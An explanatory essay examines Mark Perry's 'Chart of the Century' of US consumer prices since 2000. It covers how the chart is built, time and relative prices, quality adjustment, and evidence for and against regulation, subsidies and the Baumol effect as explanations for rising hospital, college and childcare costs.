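# Mark Perry's "Chart of the Century" and the claim that regulation blocks technology

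## What does the "Chart of the Century" show, and how is it made?

The "Chart of the Century" is a line graph of price changes for about 14 American goods and services, with overall inflation and average hourly wages for comparison. Mark Perry compiles it and updates it roughly every six months. He is an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, and a professor emeritus at the University of Michigan-Flint. Hospital care, college and childcare are at the top of the chart because their prices have risen much faster than inflation. Televisions, toys, software and mobile phone service are at the bottom, and cost less in dollars than they did 25 years ago. Many readers take the contrast as proof that government involvement raises prices and keeps technology out, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has used it as the basis for an argument about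 artificial intelligence.

Every price line comes from the Consumer Price Index (CPI), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure of what urban households pay. The Bureau collects prices from about 22,000 shops, hospitals and other establishments and about 6,000 housing units, and publishes an index for each category of spending as well as for the whole basket. Perry picks categories and plots each one's cumulative percentage change from a starting date. Anyone can repeat this with the published indexes. Our World in Data's *Explore updated data on how consumer prices have changed* does so for 12 categories from 1997, and shows college tuition more than tripling while television prices fall by 98 percent.

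The chart's starting date has changed over the years. The version in Perry (2018) covers January 1997 to June 2018. The one in *Cheap TVs and Exorbitant Education, Modern America in One Chart* covers January 1998 to December 2018, and more recent ones begin in January 2000. The starting date affects the results for some items. Mobile phone service was down 52 percent in the version starting in 1997. *Where Inflation Has Hit the Hardest (2000–2025)* (Neufeld, 2026), which is based on Perry's idea, has a table showing a drop of only 43 percent from 2000 to September 2025. Phone service has hardly become more expensive in the meantime, so the most likely explanation is that the table leaves out the steep price falls of the late 1990s.

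Accounts differ on who named the chart. Perry wrote in 2018 that others had called it "the Chart of the Century", and cited a MarketWatch report that people had hailed it as one of the most important economic charts of the century. A Bloomberg article he quotes in the same post describes Perry himself as the one promoting it. Oran Smith (2022), in *Chart of the Century?*, credits the name to Bruce Yandle, an economist at Clemson University.

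### Dollars, other prices and hours

The latest version runs from January 2000 to December 2025. Human Progress' *Rethinking the Cost of Living with Mark Perry's "Chart of the Century"* reports that the overall CPI rose by 92.6 percent over those years and average hourly wages by 131.1 percent. The meaning of a given line on the chart depends on whether it is compared with the CPI or with wages.

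Perry plots nominal prices, which are not adjusted for inflation. A relative price compares the price of one item with other prices, here those of the whole CPI basket. A time price is the number of hours someone earning the average wage must work to buy the item. The change in a time price is the growth factor of the dollar price divided by the growth factor of wages.

The price index for hospital and related services, for example, was 308.4 in January 2000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2000). By December 2025 it had reached 1,173.9, according to the *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers* (2026) from FRED, a data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The index rose by a factor of 3.81, so treatment that cost $1,000 in 2000 now costs about $3,810. The basket as a whole rose by a factor of 1.93, so hospital care has roughly doubled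 in price relative to other goods and services. A worker who earned $20 an hour in 2000 and got average raises would now earn $46.22. For that worker, the price of the treatment would have risen from 50 hours of work to 82, an increase of 65 percent.

Toys, by contrast, became 74 percent cheaper by Neufeld's figures, so toys that cost $100 in 2000 now cost $26. Their price fell 86 percent relative to the basket. The same worker needed five hours of work to buy them in 2000 and now needs about 34 minutes, a fall of 89 percent in the time price.

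The table below shows the results of the same calculation for all 14 items. The December 2025 figures compare index levels from January 2000 with those in FRED and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026). The figures for tuition, textbooks and childcare come from Global Markets Investor's *The rise in the prices of necessities this century has been massive*, a newsletter item whose totals for wages and inflation match those in the version of Perry's chart that runs to June 2025. The figures for the four items whose dollar prices fell come from Neufeld.

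| Item | Change in dollars | Change relative to CPI | Change in time price | Period ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital services | +281% | +98% | +65% | Dec 2025 |
| College tuition and fees | +194% | +55% | +29% | June 2025 |
| College textbooks | +181% | +48% | +24% | June 2025 |
| Childcare | +152% | +33% | +11% | June 2025 |
| Medical care services | +147% | +28% | +7% | Dec 2025 |
| Housing | +112% | +10% | −8% | Dec 2025 |
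| Food and beverages | +105% | +6% | −11% | Dec 2025 |
| New vehicles | +24% | −35% | −46% | Dec 2025 |
| Household furnishings and operations | +21% | −37% | −48% | Dec 2025 |
| Clothing | +1% | −48% | −56% | Dec 2025 |
| Mobile phone service | −43% | −70% | −75% | Sept 2025 |
| Toys | −74% | −86% | −89% | Sept 2025 |
| Software | −75% | −87% | −89% | Sept 2025 |
| Televisions | −98% | −99% | −99% | Sept 2025 |

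Ten of the 14 items rose in dollar price, but only the top five rose faster than wages. An hour of work at the average wage bought 20 percent more of the whole basket in December 2025 than in January 2000.

Housing appears on lists of things that have become unaffordable, and Neufeld correctly includes it among the essentials that have outpaced inflation, but its price rose less than wages. The Bureau's housing category mixes rent with utilities and furnishings, and its largest component is an estimate of what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes. Actual rent rose by 144 percent, more than wages, so tenants earning the average wage lost ground. The average wage also overstates the typical worker's gains. Pew Research Center calculates that median weekly earnings grew by 12.1 percent in real terms between December 1999 and December 2025. That implies a rise of about 116 percent in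 dollars, which is very close to the rise in housing prices.

Medical care is just as close to the line. Perry plots medical care *services*, but the Bureau's whole medical category, which includes drugs and equipment, rose by 130 percent, slightly less than wages. Had Perry chosen that series, four items instead of five would have risen faster than wages. The choice of category also explains why Neufeld's table, which has medical care at +129 percent, disagrees with Perry's. Neufeld's childcare figure of +185 percent is harder to explain. The Bureau's entire education category rose by 185 percent to December, so Neufeld may have used a series that includes tuition.

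The chart gives each item one line, regardless of how much households spend on it. In the Bureau's weights for November 2025, the five items that rose faster than wages make up about 9 percent of the CPI basket. Hospital services are already part of medical care services, so the chart counts them twice. The four items whose dollar prices fell make up less than 2 percent of the basket, while housing and food, in the middle of the chart, account for 59 percent.

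These weights are averages over all households, and few households spend in exactly these proportions. Fortune (2026) points out that day care and preschool have about the same weight in the index as water and sewer services. Families who pay for day care usually spend much more on it than on water and sewer services.

### Perry's three patterns

Perry's 2018 post lists three observations that people had made about the divergence. One is that prices have risen faster where there is more government involvement, a category that combines regulation (rules on what may be sold, by whom and how), subsidy and public provision. Perry's examples of more involvement are hospitals, college and childcare, and his examples of less are software, electronics, toys, cars and clothing. Another observation is that manufactured goods have become cheaper relative to services. The third is that prices have fallen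 most where foreign competition is strongest.

Readers have tended to see the pattern they were looking for in the chart. Oran Smith, writing for a free-market policy institute in South Carolina, takes it to illustrate "what happens when government involves itself with a good or service". The Bloomberg article of July 2018, which was about trade, reported that the chart was circulating at the Federal Reserve as a hint of what might happen to the price of toys and televisions if President Trump reversed globalisation.

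The chart can't show whether prices diverged because of government involvement, foreign trade, or the difference between services and manufactured goods, because its categories divide the same way under all three explanations. Hospital care is a service that can't be shipped from abroad, and government both regulates it and pays for much of it. Toys are manufactured, often abroad, and government has relatively little to do with their price. College and childcare resemble hospital care in all three respects, while televisions and clothing resemble toys.

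Two items don't fit the second and third patterns well. Textbooks are manufactured and easy to ship, yet their price nearly tripled, and mobile phone service is a service, yet its price fell by almost half. Whether they support the first pattern depends on how much one thinks government influences textbooks. Human Progress, in its mid-2025 update, names textbooks among the items that government influences most. The goods-and-services pattern has a well-developed theory behind it, the Baumol effect, in which services become more expensive because their productivity grows slowly while their employers must match wages paid elsewhere.

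### What the measurements do to the picture

The 98 percent fall in television prices comes largely from quality adjustment, a statistical correction that counts a better product at the same sticker price as a price fall. A fall that large would take a television that cost $500 in 2000 down to $10, but nobody has bought a new one in a shop at that price.

One way the Bureau makes the correction is with a hedonic model, which splits a product's price into implicit prices for each of its important features. Suppose a $500 television is replaced by a new one at the same price, with a sharper picture that is worth $100 according to the model. Shoppers still pay $500, but the Bureau treats the new television as a $400 version of the old one and records a 20 percent price drop. Such drops compound, so an index that falls 14 percent a year, through any mix of better screens and lower sticker prices,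 falls 98 percent in 26 years.

Buyers do gain when they get a better television for the same money. Human Progress calculates that the hours of work that bought one television in 2000 would now buy almost 120, but this means 120 sets of 2000 quality, not 120 of today's sets. In a note on the data, Neufeld explains that the index for technology products, including software, can fall steeply even when sticker prices don't change. The Bureau also adjusts car prices for quality, so the 24 percent rise for new vehicles is smaller than the rise in the prices dealers charge.

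Service prices are adjusted less for quality, because it is hard to measure how much better a hip replacement is than it was in 2000. A 2016 Brookings literature review, quoted by the economics writer Noah Smith in Noahpinion's *Service costs aren't exploding anymore*, found that adjusting for quality significantly reduces the rise in health prices, and that they "may even have declined relative to other prices". If the review is right, some of the gap between the top and bottom of the chart exists because statisticians measure progress in televisions better than progress in medicine. How much is unclear, and the relative decline in health prices is only a possibility. Quality adjustment would also do little to help a parent pay for day care.

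American colleges discount their list tuition prices, often heavily, through grants and scholarships. According to Noahpinion, neither Perry's chart nor the official inflation figures account for this aid. After aid, private non-profit four-year colleges cost less in inflation-adjusted terms than they did in the mid-2000s, and the pattern at public colleges is much the same. On that evidence, the tuition line greatly overstates what the average student's family has had to pay, though it is accurate for families who pay full price.

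The choice of index also matters for medical care. The main alternative to the CPI is the Bureau of Economic Analysis's personal consumption expenditures (PCE) price index. It covers a wider range of spending than the CPI and, as Florida Atlantic University's *Price Level* explains, reflects changes in what consumers buy. It also counts what government and non-profit bodies pay on consumers' behalf, which is a great deal in health care. The PCE index shows lower overall inflation than the CPI. Pew reports that prices have risen 77 percent since December 1999 by the PCE index and 93 percent by the CPI.

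The CPI shows medical prices continuing to rise faster than other prices through the 2010s and slowing only after the pandemic, while the PCE index shows that they stopped outpacing other prices in 2009 and have since risen more slowly. Noah Smith gives two reasons for the difference. Health care has a larger weight in the PCE index, so rising medical prices raise the overall index more, which narrows the gap between them. The PCE index's compilers also try harder to adjust for improvements in treatment.

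### Have the rises stopped?

A cumulative chart is slow to show a change in trend. An item whose price soared until 2010 and then rose only as fast as wages will still finish near the top in 2025, and people quote the percentage at the end of the line. Noah Smith thinks health care and college have followed this pattern, and that the public debate is about a decade out of date.

Smith's main evidence on health is spending as a share of the economy. It rose quickly until about 1990 and more slowly until 2009, then levelled off, and was no higher in 2024 than in 2009. The volume of care per person kept growing, which suggests that the share didn't level off because people were going without treatment. Smith also divides median income by an index of health prices to see how much care a typical income buys. By this measure, care became steadily less affordable until about 1990, held level, and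 has become more affordable since about 2012. It is now about as affordable as it was in the early 1980s. Smith offers two possible causes: the cost controls in the Affordable Care Act of 2010, and Americans reaching the limit of what they would pay.

Hospital prices in the CPI do not fit this account well. They rose 6.7 percent in 2025, when overall inflation was 2.7 percent. By September 2026, the seasonally adjusted index at FRED was 10.7 percent above its December 2024 level, a pace of about 6 percent a year. Both can be true, because hospitals are only part of health care and the CPI is not the PCE index. Still, the steepest line on Perry's chart is getting steeper relative to inflation, so the problem of rising hospital prices is not over.

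The case for college is stronger. Even before financial aid, tuition has fallen since the pandemic when adjusted for inflation, and college tuition and fees in the CPI rose by only 1.5 percent in 2025. Smith attributes this to weaker demand. Enrolment peaked in 2010 and then declined, including as a share of young people, and colleges with fewer applicants have less room to raise prices.

Smith concedes that the recent improvements have not undone the large increases of the 1980s, 1990s and early 2000s, and that Americans still pay far more for health care and college, relative to their incomes, than Europeans or Asians do. Smith makes a larger concession about childcare, naming it as the clearest case of a service that is still becoming less affordable. Day care and preschool prices rose by 4.8 percent in 2025. They have not levelled off, and no obvious gain in quality or hidden discount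 offsets the increase.

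## Does government involvement explain the rising prices?

American governments help some parents pay for childcare and limit how many children each worker may look after. Perry thinks this kind of involvement explains the whole chart. In *Government Involvement Drives Up Costs*, an infographic from the libertarian magazine Reason, he says the obvious conclusion is that "the more government regulation, the greater are the increases in prices over time".

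A blunter version that often circulates with the chart describes the falling lines as prices subject to free market forces and the rising ones as prices "subject to regulatory capture by government". Critics sometimes attribute this comment to Perry, but he was quoting "somebody on Twitter". The comment also reverses the normal meaning of regulatory capture, which is that an industry has gained control of the rules meant to restrain it and uses them to keep competitors out. Capture in that normal sense is central to the best version of Perry's argument.

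The chart alone can't show that government involvement raises prices, as some of its admirers accept. In *The Power of Markets*, Koedel calls the price data descriptive and "not meant to be a rigorous causal analysis", though he adds that such patterns usually reflect a real effect. Supporting the claim requires a mechanism and evidence from cases where researchers can separate the effect of government from other causes.

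### Subsidised demand and restricted supply

In *Cost Disease Socialism*, a report for the Niskanen Center think tank, Teles, Hammond and Takash (2021) explain how subsidies and regulation together raise prices. People who need health care or childcare have no real substitute for it, so they keep buying when the price goes up. Subsidies add to this demand. In most markets, higher prices would attract new producers, and competition would bring prices back down, but in these sectors licensing and other rules hold new producers back. Existing producers therefore collect much of the subsidy through higher prices. Voters find the service as unaffordable as before and ask for a larger subsidy, which raises prices again.

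Suppose a town has 100 childcare places at $1,000 a month, and every $100 off the parents' bill brings in ten more children. The government starts paying $400 a month towards each place. If providers open 30 new places for every $100 rise in the price they receive, that price settles at $1,100. If tight rules mean they open only ten new places for every $300 rise, it settles at $1,300.

| Situation | Price providers receive | Parents pay | Places |
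|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | $1,000 | $1,000 | 100 |
| $400 subsidy, supply expands easily | $1,100 | $700 | 130 |
| $400 subsidy, rules restrict supply | $1,300 | $900 | 110 |
| $1,200 subsidy, rules restrict supply | $1,900 | $700 | 130 |

Providers capture a quarter of the subsidy when supply expands easily and three-quarters when it doesn't. To lower parents' bill to $700 despite the restrictions, the government would have to triple the subsidy, which would nearly double the original price.

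Teles and colleagues find restrictions like this throughout the top half of Perry's chart. "Certificate of need" laws in some states let existing hospitals block new ones, and federal law prohibits new physician-owned hospitals. Public and private bodies halted the creation of new medical school places for decades because they feared a surplus of doctors. In the late 1990s most states limited how insurers could cut costs, as part of a backlash against "managed care". The report cites an estimate that the backlash added two percentage points of GDP to health spending. For colleges, it cites a 2017 study by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which found that tuition rises by about 60 cents for each extra dollar in the maximum subsidised student loan. That increase is between the two cases in the example.

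But the report doesn't support Perry's simple rule that more government means higher prices. It attributes the rising price most students pay at public colleges to *cuts* in state support. It also praises Canada, where government gives hospitals lump sums and caps their budgets, for avoiding the wasteful investment common among American non-profit hospitals. In this account, government's effect on prices depends on how it pays and what it restricts. Many people who don't share Perry's politics could accept that. Dean Baker, an economist at the left-leaning Center for Economic and Policy Research, dislikes the report's framing but would probably back 80 to 90 percent of its proposals.

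The $400 subsidy in the example raises the price only once, but Perry's chart shows prices climbing for 25 years. A subsidy or restriction that never changes can explain why hospital care is expensive. For government involvement to explain why it keeps getting more expensive, the subsidies must grow, the rules must tighten, or the rules must prevent improvements that would otherwise have lowered costs.

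### Three claims in one

Perry's phrase "government involvement" covers three separate claims, two of which are that subsidies raise prices, as in the table, and that rules raise costs. For example, if a childcare worker costs $3,000 a month and a new law cuts the number of children per worker from five to four, the staff cost per child rises from $600 to $750.

The remaining claim is that rules keep better technology out. If new equipment let one worker look after six children as safely as four, the staff cost could fall from $750 per child to $500, but a legal limit of four children per worker would keep it at $750. The price would stay the same when the equipment was invented, then keep rising with wages every year, even if the law didn't change.

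Only this last claim says that regulation blocks technology, and it is the hardest to test because it requires evidence about methods that nobody was allowed to use. Teles and colleagues refer to "technological lock-in", and their most concrete example is kidney dialysis. Many countries normally provide it at home, which most patients prefer and which costs less in the long run. American providers have been slow to offer home dialysis, partly because they are paid per treatment and because home equipment costs more at the start. The obstacle in this case is a payment formula rather than a rule forbidding the machines.

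### Medicare and hospital spending

The best evidence on subsidies comes from the introduction of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for the elderly, in 1966. In *The Aggregate Effects of Health Insurance*, Finkelstein (2007) compared regions where Medicare expanded insurance cover by different amounts. Before Medicare, 49 percent of elderly people in New England lacked substantial private hospital insurance, compared with 88 percent in Alabama, Kentucky, Mississippi and Tennessee. If insurance drives spending, hospital spending should have accelerated most where the most people gained cover.

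Finkelstein estimates that Medicare raised total hospital spending by 37 percent in its first five years, after inflation. An earlier RAND Corporation experiment, which randomly assigned people to insurance plans, implied an increase of only 5.6 percent. Finkelstein argues that the estimates differ because insuring a few people doesn't change what hospitals do, whereas insuring nearly all the elderly at once makes it worthwhile to open new hospitals and buy new equipment. New hospitals accounted for about half of the 37 percent increase.

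This is strong evidence that public money can enlarge an industry, but weaker evidence about Perry's chart, because Finkelstein measured what hospitals spent, not what they charged. Admissions rose by 32 percent, so most of the extra spending seems to have gone toward treating more patients. A rough extrapolation in the study suggests that the spread of public and private insurance could explain half of the growth in real health spending per person between 1950 and 1990, though Finkelstein advises considerable caution about this estimate.

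The study suggests that government money brought technology into hospitals, and that spending rose partly for that reason. Critics of government who cite Perry's chart argue the opposite about technology. Before Medicare, new hospital technologies such as post-operative recovery rooms were less common in the regions with little insurance. Open-heart surgery and cardiac intensive care, which spread after Medicare began, were about as common there as elsewhere. Finkelstein had no data on these two technologies from before 1966 and calls the result speculative.

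### Staffing rules in childcare

Staffing ratios in child care are a good test of whether rules raise costs, because states set their own and a stricter ratio directly raises the wage bill per child. AEI's *Childcare Regulation and Affordability* (2025) reports that a year of toddler care costs an average of $20,196 in the states with the strictest ratios and $7,254 in the state with the most lenient. But the gap also reflects differences in wages and rents, which would exist between a strict state like New York and a lenient one like Mississippi even if their ratios were the same.

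The Mercatus Center's *Regulation and the Cost of Child Care* gives a more useful estimate. Across several statistical models, care costs 9 to 20 percent less where each worker is allowed to look after one more infant. This too is an association, but its size is plausible, because moving from four infants per worker to five cuts the staff cost per infant by 20 percent, and staff are only part of a centre's costs.

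Studies that follow the same places over time have measured the supply of childcare instead of its price, with conflicting results. Hotz and Xiao (2011) tracked individual childcare centres in 1987, 1992 and 1997 as states changed their rules. Stricter staff-to-child ratios reduced the number of centres, especially in poorer areas, but raised the share with national accreditation, mainly in richer areas, so some parents got better care for the money.

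*Effect of Child Care Regulations on Child Care Markets* (Lee, Sojourner and colleagues, 2024) repeated the exercise with data from the 2010s and found no statistically significant effect on the number of centres in a county. That result is weak evidence of no effect, because states changed their ratios only eight times in the period, and never by more than about 12 percent. The study also compared providers within ten miles of a state border, where strict rules should push centres to the lenient side. In poorer border areas, stricter ratios were associated with more childcare jobs. Centres may have hired more people to look after the same number of children, which would raise costs without reducing supply.

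Together, these studies make it likely that staffing rules raise the cost of childcare, but none shows that the rules explain why the price has risen so much since 2000. In the data used by Lee and colleagues, most states didn't change their ratios between 2011 and 2017, while childcare kept getting more expensive. None of the studies identifies a technology that the rules kept out.

### Land-use rules and building technology

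Housebuilding provides the closest thing to a test of the technology claim. *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?* (D’Amico, Glaeser and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of homes built per American construction worker was flat from 1900 to 1940, grew quickly after the Second World War and plummeted after 1970. Construction labour productivity fell by 40 percent between 1970 and 2000, according to ITIF (2025), a technology think tank. The post-war boom shows that productivity growth is possible in housebuilding.

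In the study's explanation, local land-use rules, which multiplied from about 1970, limit the size of building projects, and small projects support only small firms. A small firm can't spread the cost of a new method over thousands of identical houses, so it has little reason to develop one. The firms' size also helps to distinguish this explanation from the idea that rules keep out new competitors. Such rules would leave an industry with a few large firms, but American construction firms are unusually small, and they are particularly small and unproductive in places with strict land-use rules.

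Patent data also fit this account. The Cato Institute's *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?*, a summary of the research, reports that patenting in construction kept pace with manufacturing through the 1950s. After 1970, patents per employee rose sharply in manufacturing and declined in construction.

D'Amico and colleagues calculate that housebuilders would be about 60 percent more productive if they were as large as manufacturers. This assumes that half of the observed link between size and productivity is causal, and the true share could be smaller. The timing isn't decisive either, since state and federal environmental rules also proliferated in the early 1970s, as the NBER's *The Stagnation of US Construction Productivity* notes. Still, the study has a clear mechanism and several kinds of evidence that support it, and no one has produced as much for hospitals or childcare.

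In housing, regulation "blocked technology" only indirectly. Rules limiting what could go on a plot of land made innovation unprofitable as a side effect, though no planning board banned a better way to build a house. Housing is in the middle of Perry's chart, so the best evidence that regulation holds back technology doesn't come from one of the extreme cases.

### Cars, private schools and pets

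If government involvement raises prices, heavily regulated goods should have become expensive, and services that government mostly leaves alone should not have. Cars, which Perry treats as lightly regulated, don't fit this prediction. Federal rules cover their crash safety, emissions and fuel economy, yet their prices have risen far less than inflation.

Defenders can reply that car regulation is of a different kind, because it sets standards for the finished car but doesn't cap how many cars a worker may build or let Ford veto a new Toyota factory. Foreign competition, one of Perry's own three patterns, also keeps prices down. Productivity figures support the reply. American carmakers built 4.8 cars per employee in 1939 and about 25 in 2020, according to the NBER. Cars might have become cheaper still with fewer rules, and quality adjustment makes their price line look more favorable. But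 defenders who make this reply give up the claim that prices rise with the *amount* of regulation, and replace it with a narrower one about rules that restrict supply or fix how producers must work.

John Tamny, the editor of RealClearMarkets, is a critic of government but thinks the chart is a poor argument against it. In a May 2026 column, he points out that private schools below college level have also raised their fees, even though their students can't get the federal loans that conservatives blame for rising college fees. Tamny attributes the increases to freer trade, which made many people around the world much richer. They now bid against each other for things in limited supply, including places at American schools and universities, hospital treatment and suites at the Hotel Bel-Air in Los Angeles. The bidders include foreign students, who don't get federal loans.

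The column gives no figures for school fees, so it can't show whether they rose as fast as college tuition or only somewhat faster than inflation. Someone who blames government for rising prices could also accept the whole column and ask why places stay limited when so many families are willing to pay. Famous schools may prefer to stay small, but zoning and accreditation can make it hard to open new ones. The New York estimate is about how much loans add to tuition, and it can be correct even if other forces also push fees up. But the example does rule out student loans as the only reason education gets more expensive.

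Pet care is the most carefully studied of the three. Einav, Finkelstein and Gupta (2017), in *Is American Pet Health Care (Also) Uniquely Inefficient?*, compare it with human health care because vets and doctors do similar work under very different institutions. Fewer than 1 percent of pets had insurance, and government is much less involved than in human health care. Yet between 1996 and 2012, after inflation, pet-owning households' spending on pets rose by 60 percent, and their out-of-pocket spending on their own health care and insurance rose by almost 50 percent. The pattern was similar for vets' bills alone. Employment in vets' practices nearly doubled by 2013, while employment in doctors' offices grew by about 40 percent.

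The best reply is that higher spending doesn't necessarily mean higher prices. Marginal Revolution's *Maybe pet health care is not seeing as much cost inflation* (2019) quotes an analysis by the insurer Nationwide and Purdue University, based on 30 million pet insurance claims. The price of a basket of common veterinary procedures fell 6 percent in real terms from January 2009 to December 2017. Over the same years, medical prices for humans rose faster than general inflation in the CPI. If the basket is representative, owners were spending more because they bought more treatment, and the absence of insurance may have held prices down. The economist Tyler Cowen, who writes the blog, doesn't consider the issue settled. The basket covers routine procedures and leaves out the expensive new treatments that may account for much of the growth in spending.

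Government is involved in pet care too, since vets need licences. Einav and colleagues also suggest that techniques developed for human patients may spread to animals, so some of the growth in pet spending could result indirectly from the money that insurers and Medicare put into human medicine. Both their study and Finkelstein's Medicare study measure spending, not the price of treating a human patient, so neither can show why the hospital line on Perry's chart is so steep.

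## Can uneven productivity growth explain the chart without regulation?

Vets, nurses and childcare workers do work that machines have barely sped up. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol argued that such work gets more expensive even if government leaves it alone, because other kinds of work keep getting faster. *Why Are the Prices So D\*mn High?* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2019) argues that this explains the rising cost of American health care and education. Its publisher, the Mercatus Center, promotes market-oriented ideas, so Helland and Tabarrok had no obvious motive to play down regulation's role.

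Their example is a string quartet by Beethoven. Four musicians took 40 minutes to play it in 1826, or 2.66 hours of labour in all, and a performance took just as long in 2010. The average production worker earned $1.14 an hour in 1826, in modern dollars, so the labour in one performance was worth $3.02. By 2010 the wage was $26.44 and the same labour was worth $70.33, about 23 times as much.

Factories had become much more efficient and could pay much more, so a violinist still earning an 1826 wage would have left to work in one. Concert organisers had to match what their players could earn elsewhere, and because the players still produced the same amount of music per hour, the price of a performance went up.

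Helland and Tabarrok dislike the name "cost disease" because growing wealth causes the rise in relative prices. A society that needs less labour to make other goods can afford at least as many concerts as before, even though each concert costs more relative to those goods.

### The arithmetic

If labour is the only cost, one unit of anything costs the hourly wage divided by output per hour. When wages grow at a yearly rate *w* and productivity at *g*, the cost after *t* years is the original cost multiplied by ((1 + *w*) ÷ (1 + *g*))^*t*.

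Suppose real wages grow by 2 percent a year for 25 years. A service with no productivity growth then costs 64 percent more. If its productivity grows by 1 percent a year, it still costs 28 percent more, because wages have grown faster than productivity. A television whose makers raise their productivity by 18 percent a year, counting better pictures as extra output, costs about 97 percent less.

*You Don't Understand the 'Chart of the Century'* (Vincent 2026) uses this formula to simulate Perry's chart. In the simulation, productivity grows by 18 percent a year for televisions, 10 percent for toys and 9 percent for software, but by only 0.4 percent for childcare, 0.2 percent for college and zero for hospitals. Everyone earns the same wage, which grows at a weighted average of the productivity growth in five goods industries. The lines spread apart much as they do on the real chart, although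 the model contains no subsidies, rules or monopolies.

Vincent chose these growth rates for illustration and did not estimate them from data, so the simulation shows only that uneven productivity growth could produce a chart of this shape. It also matches the price differences among services less closely than the difference between services and goods. With Vincent's rates, the price of hospital care rises about 10 percent relative to childcare over 25 years, but it actually rose about 50 percent. To reproduce that increase, Vincent would have to assume that hospitals became less productive every year.

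### A test on 139 industries

Helland and Tabarrok compared price changes in 139 American industries from 1987 to 2016 with growth in multifactor productivity, the part of output growth that doesn't come from extra labour, equipment, energy, materials or bought-in services. Prices rose most in the industries where productivity grew least. Computer makers became far more productive and their prices fell, while drug makers became less productive and their prices rose.

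The theory also implies that costs grow faster in industries that employ many graduates, because graduates' pay has risen faster than other people's. Helland and Tabarrok sorted the industries into 16 groups by productivity growth and by the share of workers with a college education. Prices rose relatively little where productivity grew quickly, even in industries with many graduates. The largest increases by far were in industries with both the slowest productivity growth and the highest share of graduates.

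They then tested two other explanations, regulation and market power. To measure regulation, they used an index based on the text of the Code of Federal Regulations, which estimates how many rules apply to each industry. Industries whose rules multiplied did not raise their prices noticeably more than others. To measure market power, they used the share of sales that goes to an industry's four largest firms. Prices rose slightly more where that share grew, but the link disappeared when they left out tobacco, petroleum and coal products.

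This is the broadest evidence in the dispute, but it is correlational, and part of the correlation comes from how output is measured. Statisticians calculate an industry's real output by dividing its revenue by its price index. If they overlook an improvement in surgery, they overstate the rise in its price and understate the growth in its productivity, so the two seem to move in opposite directions. The sample is also a poor match for the top of Perry's chart, since roughly two-thirds of the industries are in manufacturing and none is in education.

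The regulation test has larger gaps. It counts only federal rules, but states set childcare staffing ratios, license doctors and decide whether a new hospital may open, and local governments control zoning. It also measures the *change* in regulation since 1987, so an industry that has kept the same strict rules since then would show no increase, even if those rules had prevented every improvement. The index leaves out subsidies. The test is good evidence that the growth of federal regulation doesn't explain price rises across the economy, but weak evidence about childcare or hospitals. Helland and Tabarrok themselves suspect that regulation raises prices, and expect closer studies of particular rules to find important effects.

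They also exempt subway construction from their theory. Building a line in New York or Los Angeles costs two to ten times as much as in cities in other developed countries, which they blame on union contracts that require inefficient methods and a legal system that lets many parties block a project. They treat subways differently from health care and education because Americans make do with century-old subways rather than pay for new ones, but have bought more health care and education as prices rose. Rising costs alone should have made people buy less, but the Baumol effect comes with rising incomes, so people can buy more despite higher prices. Subsidies also lead people to buy more at higher prices, so this doesn't rule out the account of Teles and colleagues, in which subsidies increase demand while rules restrict supply.

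A bigger problem for explanations based on recent policy is that college costs were already rising quickly decades earlier. Helland and Tabarrok cite Baumol's collaborator William Bowen, who found that the cost of college education rose twentyfold between 1905 and 1966, while economy-wide costs rose less than fourfold. Most of that increase came before the federal student loans that Perry's supporters blame. The evidence on health care is less clear. Spending per person grew fastest in the 1960s, at 6.2 percent a year after inflation, when productivity was also growing quickly. But Medicare began in the same decade, so the timing is consistent with both explanations.

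### Prices that rose faster than wages

According to the formula, the price of a service with no productivity growth and average pay should rise as fast as wages. A hospital treatment that cost $1,000 in January 2000 should therefore have cost about $2,310 in December 2025. It cost $3,810, which is 65 percent more, a gap that grew by 1.9 percent a year. This excess equals the rise in the time price, which was 29 percent for college tuition, 11 percent for childcare and 7 percent for medical care services.

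The theory explains the prices of childcare and of medical services as a whole well, but hospital prices poorly. Real wages grew by only about 20 percent over the period, not the 64 percent in the worked example, so the Baumol effect on its own would have made hospital care about 20 percent more expensive relative to the CPI basket. It became 98 percent more expensive. The 20 percent estimate is also generous to the theory, because hospitals buy computers and other manufactured goods that should have become cheaper.

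The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander noticed a similar problem in *Book Review*, a 2019 Slate Star Codex post on Helland and Tabarrok's book. He found most of the book convincing, but objected that the Baumol effect shouldn't make anything less affordable, since incomes rise along with prices. Yet the average man had to work five months to pay for a year's tuition at a private college in 1971, and 14 months in 2016.

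Alexander withdrew this objection a week later in Slate Star Codex's *Followup On The Baumol Effect* (2019). Suppose a factory worker, a violinist and a farmer all earn $10 an hour, and a concert costs $10. Factories become more productive, and the factory worker's wage rises to $50. The violinist's wage must then rise to $50 to keep the violinist from leaving for a factory job, so the concert's price rises to $50 too. If the farmer still earns $10, the farmer must work five hours to buy a concert instead of one. The farmer can therefore afford fewer concerts, even though society as a whole can afford more.

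Alexander is right that the Baumol effect can hurt people whose wages lag behind. But this can't explain why hospital prices and tuition rose faster than the *average* wage, so something else must have pushed them up.

### Where the excess could come from

Hospitals and colleges employ many highly trained people, whose pay may have risen faster than average. According to Helland and Tabarrok's figures, the real incomes of American doctors and nurses tripled between 1960 and 2016, while mean income rose by half. Their pay doubled relative to the average, or rose about 1.2 percent a year. At that pace, it would have risen about 38 percent relative to average pay since 2000. Even if hospitals spent all their money on doctors and nurses, that increase would account for only part of the 65 percent excess.

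Alexander doubts that doctors' and teachers' pay rose so much. Other sources' estimates of the increase in doctors' pay since 1960 range from almost nothing to about 50 percent, and doctors' pay is only about a fifth of health spending. American schoolteachers earned 6 percent more than in 1970, after inflation, while spending per pupil had more than doubled. Helland and Tabarrok report a much larger rise in spending per teacher, but their series begins in 1950, grew fastest before 1970 and includes benefits and supplies. Benefits don't explain the gap between teachers' pay and school spending, since salaries and benefits together took a smaller share of school budgets in 2016 than in 1990, according to Slate Star Codex.

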